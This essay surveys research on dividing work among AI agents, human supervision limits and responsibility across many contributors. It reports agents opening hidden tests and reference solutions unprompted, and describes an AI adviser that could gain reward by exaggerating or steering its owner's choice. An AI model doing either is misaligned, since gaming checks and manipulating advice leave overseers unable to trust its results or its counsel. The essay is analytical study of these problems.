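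The researchers then gave two agents versions of one rule that differed on whether an order for zero items is valid. They told no one about the difference, and the tests accepted only one version. Pairs of agents now failed in 37% of runs.

The researchers expected a coordinator to help, since somebody had to settle the conflict. Results were mixed at first, when teams could use shared files as they liked. Four-agent teams succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with a coordinator and 12 of 20 without one, while eight-agent teams succeeded in 8 of 10 with one and 18 of 20 without. The researchers then discovered that agents had been opening the hidden tests and the reference solution, although nobody had suggested it. They repeated the eight-agent runs with dummy files in place of the real ones, and teams succeeded in 69 of 93 runs with a coordinator and 69 of 91 without one.

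This result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of coordinator. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, every result had to pass through the coordinating agent. Destefanis and Aste only told one agent in its instructions that it was the coordinator. The other agents could ignore it, and message traffic did not concentrate around it.

The test is also an imperfect measure of how well a team settles a conflict. A team could notice the disagreement, discuss it sensibly, agree on the wrong version and fail. No agent could tell which version the tests enforced, even by coordinating with the others. In the shop, only the owner knows whether a customer may order zero coats.

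A second task produced a clearer failure. Eight calculation steps turned a list of sales into invoices, and each agent handled some consecutive steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed in all ten, always because of rounding. The instructions for the seventh step said to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for the eighth said to round each figure once, at the end. Rounding before adding can change the total. If three items each carry $0.334 in tax, rounding each one first gives $0.99, and rounding the total gives $1.00.

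In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could see that the instructions belonged together. In the teams of eight, each half of the rule was given to a different agent. These teams discussed rounding in all ten runs and exchanged more messages than the teams of four, but never settled the question. Destefanis and Aste conclude that no agent was responsible for the boundary between the two steps. They also cite a study of code-writing teams that traced three quarters of the failures it analysed to the boundary between the planning agent and the coding agent.

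### The number of agents

Brooks's count of pairs suggests that the number of messages should grow with the square of the team's size. Destefanis and Aste found that at first it does. On the task with the divided description, messages rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight, though many of these were introductions sent early in the run. On a longer chain of sixteen steps, teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages, so growth had stopped by eight agents. The largest teams mostly stopped writing to individuals and addressed the whole group instead.

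Kim and colleagues had fitted a curve to results from their own, smaller teams and extrapolated that a team of ten would take about 157 turns, more than 20 times as many as a single agent. The levelling off at sixteen agents is a reason to distrust that extrapolation, although it was measured in messages rather than turns and on different tasks.

A silent large team isn't necessarily well coordinated, and surplus agents can be a burden. When eight agents worked on the four-part description, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

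Written records can reduce this traffic. Eight-agent teams working on the divided description produced about 42% less text when the researchers required them to coordinate through shared files, because an agent could write a fact once for everybody. On the chain of calculation steps, the same requirement increased the text by about 10%, because the agents already passed their results along in files.

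*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that as teams grew, the number of tokens each agent used fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. The fall per agent is weaker evidence for teams of eight than it sounds, because dividing a job reduces each agent's share even when it saves no tokens overall. For example, if eight agents split an 800,000-token job without any waste, each uses 100,000. A developer who pays for the whole team needs to compare the total with the time saved or the improvement in the result.

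### Work that nobody can put back together

Some results are difficult to combine even when every agent has done its part correctly. *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (Zhang, Sharma et al., 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Each agent uses its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program. Two agents can exchange text and files, but there is no way to merge the logged-in accounts, open tabs and half-completed forms on their machines. A new machine can start as a copy of only one existing machine.

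The researchers therefore designed a system in which a manager model divides the task into a "spine" and "branches". The spine is a series of subtasks in which each agent continues on a copy of the previous agent's machine. The branches are side jobs, such as looking up prices, that run on disposable machines and return only a text or a file. The manager was Claude Opus 4.8, and cheaper models did the work. The table shows the percentage of 200 long web tasks that each arrangement completed in full. MACU, the earlier multi-agent system, splits tasks without planning for machines that can't be merged.

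| Model doing the work | One agent | MACU | Spine and branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0 | 28.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.0 | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With the strongest of the three worker models, MACU did worse than a single agent, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb. In one case, after three agents had prepared parts of a travel plan, MACU continued from the wrong machine, lost an interactive route map and had to rebuild it. The spine-and-branches system avoided such losses and gained 12 points with the same model, so the point at which teams stop helping depends on how well the division suits the work, not only on how good the model is.

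Part of the gain may come from the team's larger total step limit. A single agent could take 100 steps, while each agent in a team could take 60. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the team took 170 steps and cost $2.87 per task, while the single agent took 74 steps and cost $1.20. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues compared systems as a user might run them, without equalizing expense.

They also ran the parts of their system separately on 45 of the tasks. A single agent completed 28, branches alone 30, the spine alone 32 and the full system 33. The spine alone resembles the arrangement with the shop's weekly workers, except that each successor inherits the machine exactly as it was, not just the files. This series of short episodes did at least as well as one agent working straight through, although the four-task difference could be chance and the spine had a larger allowance.

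The same system did worse than a single agent on another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the worker and compared the two on the 65 tasks that the manager had chosen to split. The single agent averaged 0.22 out of 1 and the team 0.16. The team ran into a 90-minute time limit on 21 tasks, and the single agent never did. On the 44 tasks that the team finished, the two scored about the same. The single agent also scored as well on the other 21 as on the 44, so the team ran out of time because it had used it on coordination, not because those tasks were unusually hard.

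The manager had created branches for trivial jobs, such as reading a PDF, that took an agent only a few steps. Zhang and colleagues then told it to split off only work that was both independent and substantial. About 18% of the benchmark's tasks, 19 in all, contained such work, and on these the team of agents did better, scoring 0.17 against 0.12. The improvement is only suggestive, because 19 tasks are few and the principle came from failures on the same benchmark. Still, Zhang and colleagues, who had built a system for dividing tasks among agents, concluded that about four in five of the benchmark's tasks were better left whole.

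### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each worker a single step of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, language models that tried to solve such puzzles in one go lost track after at most a few hundred moves.

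In the new system, a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made each move. The call received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. It returned the next move and the resulting position, then ended.

Even a very reliable worker fails at this length. A model that errs once in 500 moves would make about 2,100 errors along the way. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each step several times independently and accepted the first answer to get a certain number of votes, k, ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

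1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The next table applies this formula to a model that is wrong once in 500 moves.

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

A model this reliable rarely gives different answers for the same move, so reaching a lead of three takes only slightly more than three answers per move. A lead of four would give the same 99.2% for a task about 500 times as long. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

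The result shows that mistakes do not have to accumulate over a long chain of tiny episodes. But the puzzle made this easier, partly because the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move are all a worker needs to know, so no context is lost between steps. The shop's code has no such short description, and a worker who finds an unexplained two-second wait in it cannot tell by looking whether the wait prevents double charges.

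Each move also has one right answer that a model can write in a fixed form, so a simple program can check whether two answers match. If five workers each added discount codes to the shop, they would produce five different programs, and choosing among them by vote would require judging which was best.

Voting also depends on errors being independent and fairly rare. Suppose the instructions for a step mislead the model, so that it answers correctly only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time, which is worse than taking a single answer. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this danger by discarding answers that were unusually long or had the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Such checks would not catch a well-written answer based on a false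 assumption, such as that the stock count on a page is current.

Finally, people had already done the difficult part by planning the whole task in advance, and nothing that happened along the way could make the plan wrong. The instructions gave workers a known rule for the puzzle. On every other move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed order. On the moves in between, the worker makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. This rule leads to the shortest solution, so a worker that follows it never has to weigh its own step against later ones.

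### When splitting a task helps

Whether the parts depend on one another seems to matter more than how hard the task is. On a complexity scale from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues scored financial analysis 0.41 and crafting in Minecraft 0.42, two of their six types of task. Yet coordinated teams gained 81% on financial analysis and lost 50% on crafting. The agents on the financial tasks could work side by side, while each crafting step needed the result of the one before. In the shop, faster product pages and a returns form could probably go to different people with little harm. Splitting the faster product pages from the change to the stock requests would do more harm, because both rely on the same number.

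When the steps do depend on one another, the result of each step has to be easy to check. Relay's players could confirm a final answer instantly, but they had no such check for a half-finished program, so one wrong line stayed in while dozens of people worked on it. The Tower of Hanoi system checked every move before building on it. Tests for parts of a program, which some Relay players wrote, make partial results easier to check, but only for the properties that somebody thinks to test.

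The more a new worker has to absorb, the longer an episode must be. A call that needs only the position of 20 disks can end after a single move. A Relay player with ten pages of notes needed more than ten minutes, and the useful length would have differed from puzzle to puzzle. The spine in Zhang and colleagues' system worked around this by handing over the machine itself, so each successor did not have to rebuild what the last one had set up.

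How much coordination the work needs depends on these conditions. For the Tower of Hanoi, a short program that passed along the position and counted votes was enough, because the researchers had settled every question about the whole task in advance. The financial teams did better with an agent that compared their findings, though even without one they beat a single agent. In the invoice task, a coordinator would have had to notice that one rule was split across two agents' instructions, which the agents failed to notice in all ten runs. Giving both steps to the same agent avoided the problem almost every time and required nothing extra. The shop's owner could do the same by asking one worker to handle both the stock count on the pages and the requests to the warehouse, if she knew the two were connected.

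## Human managers as the integrators of AI services

Drexler expects AI services to help people like the shop's owner direct work made up of many tasks. The services would do most of the technical and managerial work, and people would still make the strategic decisions. How well that works depends partly on how much of the combined work one person can understand.

### Options for people to choose from

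Drexler sorts decisions by how quickly someone has to make them. In missile guidance and financial trading, a person who approves every action is too slow, so competition favours letting AI systems act directly. Large plans guide work for months or years, so people have time to compare alternatives. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so an organisation gains little by giving up the final choice. Keeping that choice doesn't have to make the organisation slow. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. A leader with little time could also pick by instinct from a list of good options.

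A human manager can rely on AI services for advice only if the advice is honest. Suppose the owner of a software project asks an AI service whether to spend the next month restructuring the code or adding features. Restructuring would be worth 100 to her, but there is only a 50% chance that she would agree to it. New features would be worth 70, with a 90% chance that she would agree. If training rewards the adviser for the results of its advice, its expected reward is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for recommending restructuring and 0.9 × 70 = 63 for recommending features. The adviser can therefore do better than honestly recommending restructuring, either by recommending features or by exaggerating the benefits of restructuring so that she is more likely to agree.

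Drexler would instead reward the adviser for how well a plan would turn out if she carried it out. Restructuring then scores 100 and features score 70, however likely she is to accept either, so the adviser gets no reward for persuading her. Drexler concedes that this could be undone if developers compete for users, because the most popular advisers may be the ones whose advice is most appealing.

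He applies the same approach to biomedical research. Many AI systems would run experiments, model biological processes and manage projects. People would oversee investments, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, as laws and institutional rules often already require. AI tools would describe each proposal's likely effects on people, and models that predict what people will object to would identify the proposals that need the overseers' limited attention.

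Choosing a plan is only part of integrating the work. If a set of AI services did the shop's ten tasks, whoever integrated them would have five duties.

| Duty | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Setting tasks | Give the stock count and the warehouse requests to the same service, with one budget and deadline |
| Carrying findings between tasks | Tell the service that speeds up the checkout why the two-second wait is there |
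| Trading tasks off | Accept slower work on discount codes so that later price changes take less time |
| Checking fit | Order more coats than the shop has, and see whether the pages and the checkout agree |
| Stopping work | End the work on gift cards if the fix for double charges turns out to need the money |

A menu of options helps managers most with setting tasks and trading them off, provided that it describes the drawbacks correctly. It helps less with carrying findings between tasks and checking that the results fit together, which depend on details inside the tasks. A manager choosing between two plans for the shop would not learn about the ten-minute stock count from them unless whoever drew them up had already noticed it.

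### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a formula for this load. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1.

If each AI agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can manage 50/10 + 1, or 6, agents. This number is called the fan-out. The person spends 10 minutes on each agent in turn, and when she finishes with the sixth, the first needs her again.

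The unattended time depends on the person as well as the machine, because someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out. A robot can also look more independent simply by being slow, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. An AI agent that spent three hours on an hour's work would let its manager supervise more agents without getting more work done.

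The formula also assumes that the person responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need help at the same time, one of them waits. A drone also waits when its operator hasn't noticed a problem. They add this waiting time to the time each machine needs from the person. If an agent waits 5 minutes on average, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 50/15 + 1, or about 4.3. If it waits 10 minutes, fan-out is 3.5.

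In a simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator supervised four military drones on planned missions. Including waiting time lowered their prediction of how many drones a person could handle by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Having the operator step in only for exceptions should have removed most of the other delays, but waiting time still lowered the prediction by 36%. They also cite several studies in which people did noticeably worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Six agents that each need 10 minutes an hour would keep a person busy all the time, while a 70% limit leaves 42 minutes, enough for four agents.

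Some AI developers expect people to supervise many more agents than that. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a scheme by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In its fourth stage, hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at the third stage and moving towards the fourth. If each agent still needed 10 minutes of attention at a time, a person could supervise 100 of them only if each ran unattended for 16.5 hours. With 1,000 agents, each would have to run unattended for nearly seven days. Otherwise the person would have to give each agent much less than 10 minutes or ignore most of them.

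### Checking whether the results fit

The fan-out formula applies to robots that work independently. An integrator also has to check whether the agents' results are consistent, and the number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of agents. It rises from 15 pairs with six results to 435 with 30.

Suppose that each agent delivers one result per cycle, that supervising it takes 10 minutes, and that comparing two results takes 2 minutes. If the person compares every pair of results, n agents take 10n minutes of supervision and n(n − 1) minutes of comparison, or n² + 9n in all. In a 60-minute cycle, four agents take 52 minutes and five would take 70, so the limit is four agents, rather than the six that a formula counting only supervision would give. Making the agents more independent also helps much less than that formula suggests.

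| Time each agent runs unattended | Agents one person can supervise, by the formula | Agents if the person also compares every pair of results |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| 500 minutes | 51 | 18 |
| 5,000 minutes | 501 | 66 |

Most pairs don't need to be compared, and a chief architect would know which ones to skip. But a manager who spends all her time answering agents has little chance to learn the system that well.

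When results overlap, conflicts can be frequent. Tian and colleagues had AI agents add two features to a program at the same time, in separate copies of the code. When both features touched the same parts of the program, 90% of the pairs worked before the copies were merged and 33.3% worked afterward. When the features touched different parts, 80% worked after merging. A system that first combined the copies in a trial version, let an agent resolve conflicts and tested the result raised the 33.3% to 63.3%. The researchers ran only ten overlapping pairs, three times each. Still, the result suggests that software can do a useful part of this checking, though it can't check what nobody has written a test for.

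Tian and colleagues also write that monitoring many live sessions quickly exhausts human attention, but they offer this as a reason for their design and do not measure it. The drone studies do measure attention, but a drone's needs are easier to describe than those of an agent halfway through changing unfamiliar code.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies provide more direct evidence, because engineers normally check one another's work before it goes into use. An engineer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments, and approves or rejects it.

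*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

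The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company handled the extra work mostly with AI reviewers. The table shows how the share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed over the study.

| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment that a person wrote | about 39% | about 21% |
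| Approval by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and little of it went to the additional work.

It's less clear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that the company accepted barely changed, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. But these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they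 can't rule out slower damage. They studied only one company, which had unusually good conditions for using AI.

Public software projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of comments that people wrote per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. About 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use still received a review, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Part of the decline may be harmless, since a long, simple change needs fewer comments per line. In the full sample, fewer than 30% of pull requests from accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes received a review.

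*On Autopilot? (2026)*, which also covers open-source projects, found that 79.0% of the accepted changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Reviewers approved such changes faster when they came from people who owned little of the code than when they came from core members, although the people who owned little of it probably knew the least about how their changes affected the rest of the program.

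### Loss of skill and vigilance

Giving a manager less to do does not necessarily make her more alert. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators lose track of a situation when they are overloaded, but also when they are bored or complacent. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without checking them properly. When automation does most of the work, the operator may not understand an unusual situation well enough to tell whether the system is handling it correctly.

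Bodkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose skills they don't use. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned developers learning a new programming library to work with or without AI. The developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, and on average they were not much faster.

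If the shop's owner steps in only for exceptions, she may become worse at recognising them. She can't tell that a checkout relying on a ten-minute-old page is an exception unless she knows how the checkout normally gets its stock count, which she would learn by doing the routine work that the agents now do.

### Remedies and what they hide

One remedy is to check a random sample thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the pieces of work would fail a check, auditors who examine 45 of them have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 45 pass is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. If 25% would fail, nine are enough. By the same calculation, a failure rate of 1% requires 230. Sampling is a good way to detect a widespread problem, but it leaves most individual failures in place. If 50 of 1,000 pieces are bad, a sample of 45 will catch about two on average.

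Checking a sample works even less well for finding conflicts between results. If the owner examines three of 30 results, she can compare only 3 of the 435 possible pairs, less than 1%. She might open the change that made product pages faster, find nothing wrong with it, and miss its conflict with the checkout change because she never opened that one.

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling work at AI companies to test whether the people responsible still understand it. Auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system and, at short notice, ask those people to explain it without help from AI, as in a doctoral defence. If the explanation fell short, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work. Nobody has tried this yet. A team could pass even if no member understood the whole, as long as someone understood each aspect. The auditors would ask how the parts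 work together, which should expose some of the gaps.

The prospect of an audit could itself make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment from 1996 in which people checked more and relied less on automation when they felt accountable for their decisions. (Whether it would be fair to hold a supervisor liable for work that she could not check is a separate question.)

AI reviewers avoid the limits of sampling because they can read everything and could even compare all 435 pairs. However, a person who relies on them sees only the problems they report, and if the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code use the same model, they may miss the same things. Automated tests can also miss problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of real software projects to judge 296 changes written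 by AI. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality and damage to other code.

The maintainers' judgments were imperfect too. When METR showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. So when an AI reviewer and a person disagree, the person may be wrong.

The owner could ask for summaries instead of reading the work. A summary after week 4 might report that product pages now load in 0.8 seconds, and one after week 8 that the warehouse gets far fewer requests. Both would be accurate, but neither would probably mention where the shop now gets its stock count, because that doesn't affect whether the task is finished.

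Some AI researchers already depend on models in this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says his colleagues increasingly rely on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code himself.

Organisations have long handled this problem by adding layers of managers. Suppose five people each supervise six agents and report to the owner. Each manager compares 15 pairs of results, and the owner compares the five managers' reports, which form 10 pairs. That makes 85 comparisons instead of 435, and nobody is overloaded. But 360 of the original pairs are results from different teams, and the owner can notice a conflict between them only if it appears in the managers' reports. Layers therefore work well if related tasks go to the same manager, which again requires somebody to know in advance which tasks are related. The managers' salaries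 also reduce the savings from using agents.

A team can also limit how much work reaches its reviewers. *Pomona (2026)* describes a system at the financial data company Bloomberg that makes small improvements to code quality. The team wanted one change a day and received 39 over 55 working days, most of which needed only a brief review. Reviewers have so little to read that they don't need a sample or a summary. But the agents produce far less than they could, and small improvements are an easier case than ten tasks that all change how the shop sells things.

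### Competition and the removal of the manager

If people's attention limits how much AI agents can produce, companies have a reason to rely less on it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo expects strong pressure to reduce people's role for efficiency. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out. The separate services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners might give it an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

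Drexler replies that people in senior positions will choose to keep their authority. They can't be sure that an AI system will always decide as they would wish, and this risk grows as they hand over higher-level decisions. The benefit shrinks, because the system could instead offer them the same decisions as options. He makes an exception for leaders who are forced out, perhaps because they have lost the trust of people with more power.

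That exception covers much of Ngo's example. A chief executive works for shareholders, and the board can replace the executive with an AI system if it believes the system would earn them more. But part of the shop owner's job is deciding what she wants from the shop, and an AI system can't replace her in that by being better at business. So Drexler's argument is stronger for people who decide on their own behalf than for managers who have to show results to someone else, and most people who integrate work in large organisations are managers.

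The disadvantage of keeping a person also depends on how often the work has to wait for them. A leader who takes a day to choose a plan for the coming year delays it by less than 0.3% of the year. If an agent needs an answer after every hour of work and its manager takes half an hour to reply, the agent is idle a third of the time. Competition should therefore create little pressure to replace people in the yearly choice, but a lot of pressure to replace them in the routine work of carrying findings between tasks and checking that they fit together. Drexler's argument is about strategic decisions and gives little reason to expect people to keep the routine work, but the quality of strategic decisions is limited by the information this work supplies.

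People can also stay formally in charge while doing less and less. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. They point out that a person can do that without understanding the work. OpenAI publishes how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks of different lengths, but people may intervene because a result visibly failed, without understanding why.

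He and colleagues describe a company where this happened although no one argued for removing people. The chief technology officer set the target, as Drexler would expect a senior person to do. Engineers kept reviewing one another's work, but late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The company measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, which rose as planned but did not reflect how much less of the code people were examining.

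## Responsibility when many components contribute to one outcome

After the one-day sale, the shop owed 180 customers a coat it did not have, and its owner could find nobody who could fairly be blamed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define it more strictly, as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of its members responsible.

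### Conditions for holding a person responsible

Whether the shop fits this definition depends on what makes a person responsible. Thompson (2017) gives the usual conditions in *Designing Responsibility*. Something the person did or failed to do must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

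| Person | Was their work a cause? | Did they know, or should they have known? | Could they have acted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in week 4, who stored copies of the pages | Yes | No, because the checkout still asked the warehouse for the true count | Yes |
| Worker in week 8, who made the checkout use the page's count | Yes | Perhaps, because the code showed that pages could be ten minutes old | Yes |
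| Worker in week 10, who tested for heavy traffic | Only by omission | No, because the task concerned traffic | Only by doing more than the task |
| Owner, who set the tasks | Yes | No, because she had never heard of a stored page | Yes |

The worker in week 8 comes closest to meeting every condition. If someone with five days to change the checkout should be expected to read all the code it relies on, that worker was negligent and is the culprit; otherwise, the shop has no culprit.

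The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. If either the stored pages or the checkout change had been missing, the shop would have oversold hardly any coats. The test therefore counts each of the two workers as a cause of nearly all 180 bad orders and can't divide the orders between them.

Suppose two engineers approve a harmful change, and either approval would have been enough to release it. Each can truthfully say that the release would have happened anyway, so neither may seem responsible. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it works for one person, it works for everyone. Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient acts. This matters at companies like the one studied by He and colleagues, where people approve many changes without comment and may each rely on someone else to check them.

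TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* gives a teaching example in which, as in the shop, the harm comes from a combination. A new material for firefighters' clothing causes cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. Four people contributed, including the director of the fire brigade, and none of them is responsible for the death.

### Doing a task, answering for it and paying for harm

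Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five meanings of "responsible", of which three matter most for divided work. Obligation is a duty to see that something happens, accountability is a duty to explain what happened, and liability is a duty to make up for harm. In a hospital, the night doctor may have to check a patient's potassium at eight, the senior doctor has to account for the patient's care, and the hospital pays if the patient wins a claim. Liability doesn't require blame, so a shop owner may have to refund 180 customers even if she did nothing wrong.

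An AI service can do a task, but it is hard to hold responsible for the result because it has no money to pay for harm and can't explain its choices once its session has ended. Penalties also work mainly by making people care about what happens to them later. A service of the kind Drexler describes has no goal beyond its task, so a fine next month gives it no reason to be careful today. Having no further goals makes such a service safer, but it also means that penalties can't deter it, so any incentive has to act on the people who build, sell or use it.

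*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), an article on climate change, proposes understanding the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. People can then look for the gap in advance by checking who has each duty.

### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, when it flew too low over Mars. The flywheels that controlled the direction it faced gradually built up speed, and small thrusters fired from time to time to slow them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path.

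The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver, operated the spacecraft. The company's ground software calculated the size of each push in pound-seconds. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California used these figures to work out the spacecraft's path, but their program treated them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the program counted each push at less than a quarter of its true size. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how the estimates of the orbiter's closest approach to Mars fell as the spacecraft drew nearer.

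| Estimate | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Plan for the course correction of 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 km |

The lowest altitude that the spacecraft could be expected to survive was 80 km.

Unlike the shop's workers, the two teams had a written agreement. The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but nobody had the job of checking that the file followed it. JPL was formally responsible for system engineering and quality assurance during the flight, but the project that operated the orbiter had no systems engineers and no mission assurance staff, who check that work meets its requirements. The board thought that a mission assurance manager could have made sure the file met the specification.

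Other people had chances to notice. The software's developers and testers didn't use the specification properly, and the board found no sign of a complete end-to-end test. Format errors in the files kept the navigators from using them for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators could tell that something was wrong with the figures, but they relied on e-mail instead of the formal reporting procedure. The spacecraft was also calculating the pushes itself, in the right units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch.

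Engineers had also cancelled a daily turn of the spacecraft that would have kept the flywheels from building up so much speed. Nobody had told the navigators. The thrusters then fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had joined the project shortly before launch and had not attended the design reviews. Just before arrival, the team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but had not prepared for one.

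The programmer who used the wrong unit caused the loss, had the specification and was free to follow it. But a wrong unit in one file is a small fault compared with the loss of a spacecraft. The board wrote that it expects mistakes on such projects and relies on other people to catch them. The navigators, the testers and the managers who left posts empty were each responsible for a different part of the failure. The case is less extreme than van de Poel's definition, in which no individual is responsible. It fits Thompson's observation that an organisational disaster can do more harm than the organisation's members, taken together, can fairly be held responsible for.

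JPL's managers saw it similarly. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, a press report from the time, JPL administrator Tom Gavin says that no one is pointing fingers at Lockheed Martin and calls the loss an "end-to-end process problem". The official announcement, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, attributes the loss to NASA's systems engineering and checks, not to the error itself.

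### Software and chains of services

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). First, many people and companies contribute to one system. Second, programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so no one feels at fault for a particular bug. Third, people blame the computer. Fourth, software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for the damage those products do. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and the manufacturer's slow response all contributed.

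In 2022, Nissenbaum returned to the four barriers with A. Feder Cooper and other colleagues. They argued that machine learning raises new problems at each one. The people who collect the data, train a model and adapt it for a product may never meet. It is also less clear what counts as a bug. If a model is right 95% of the time, its developers expect one answer in 20 to be wrong, and a person harmed by a wrong answer may be unable to point to any mistake in the program.

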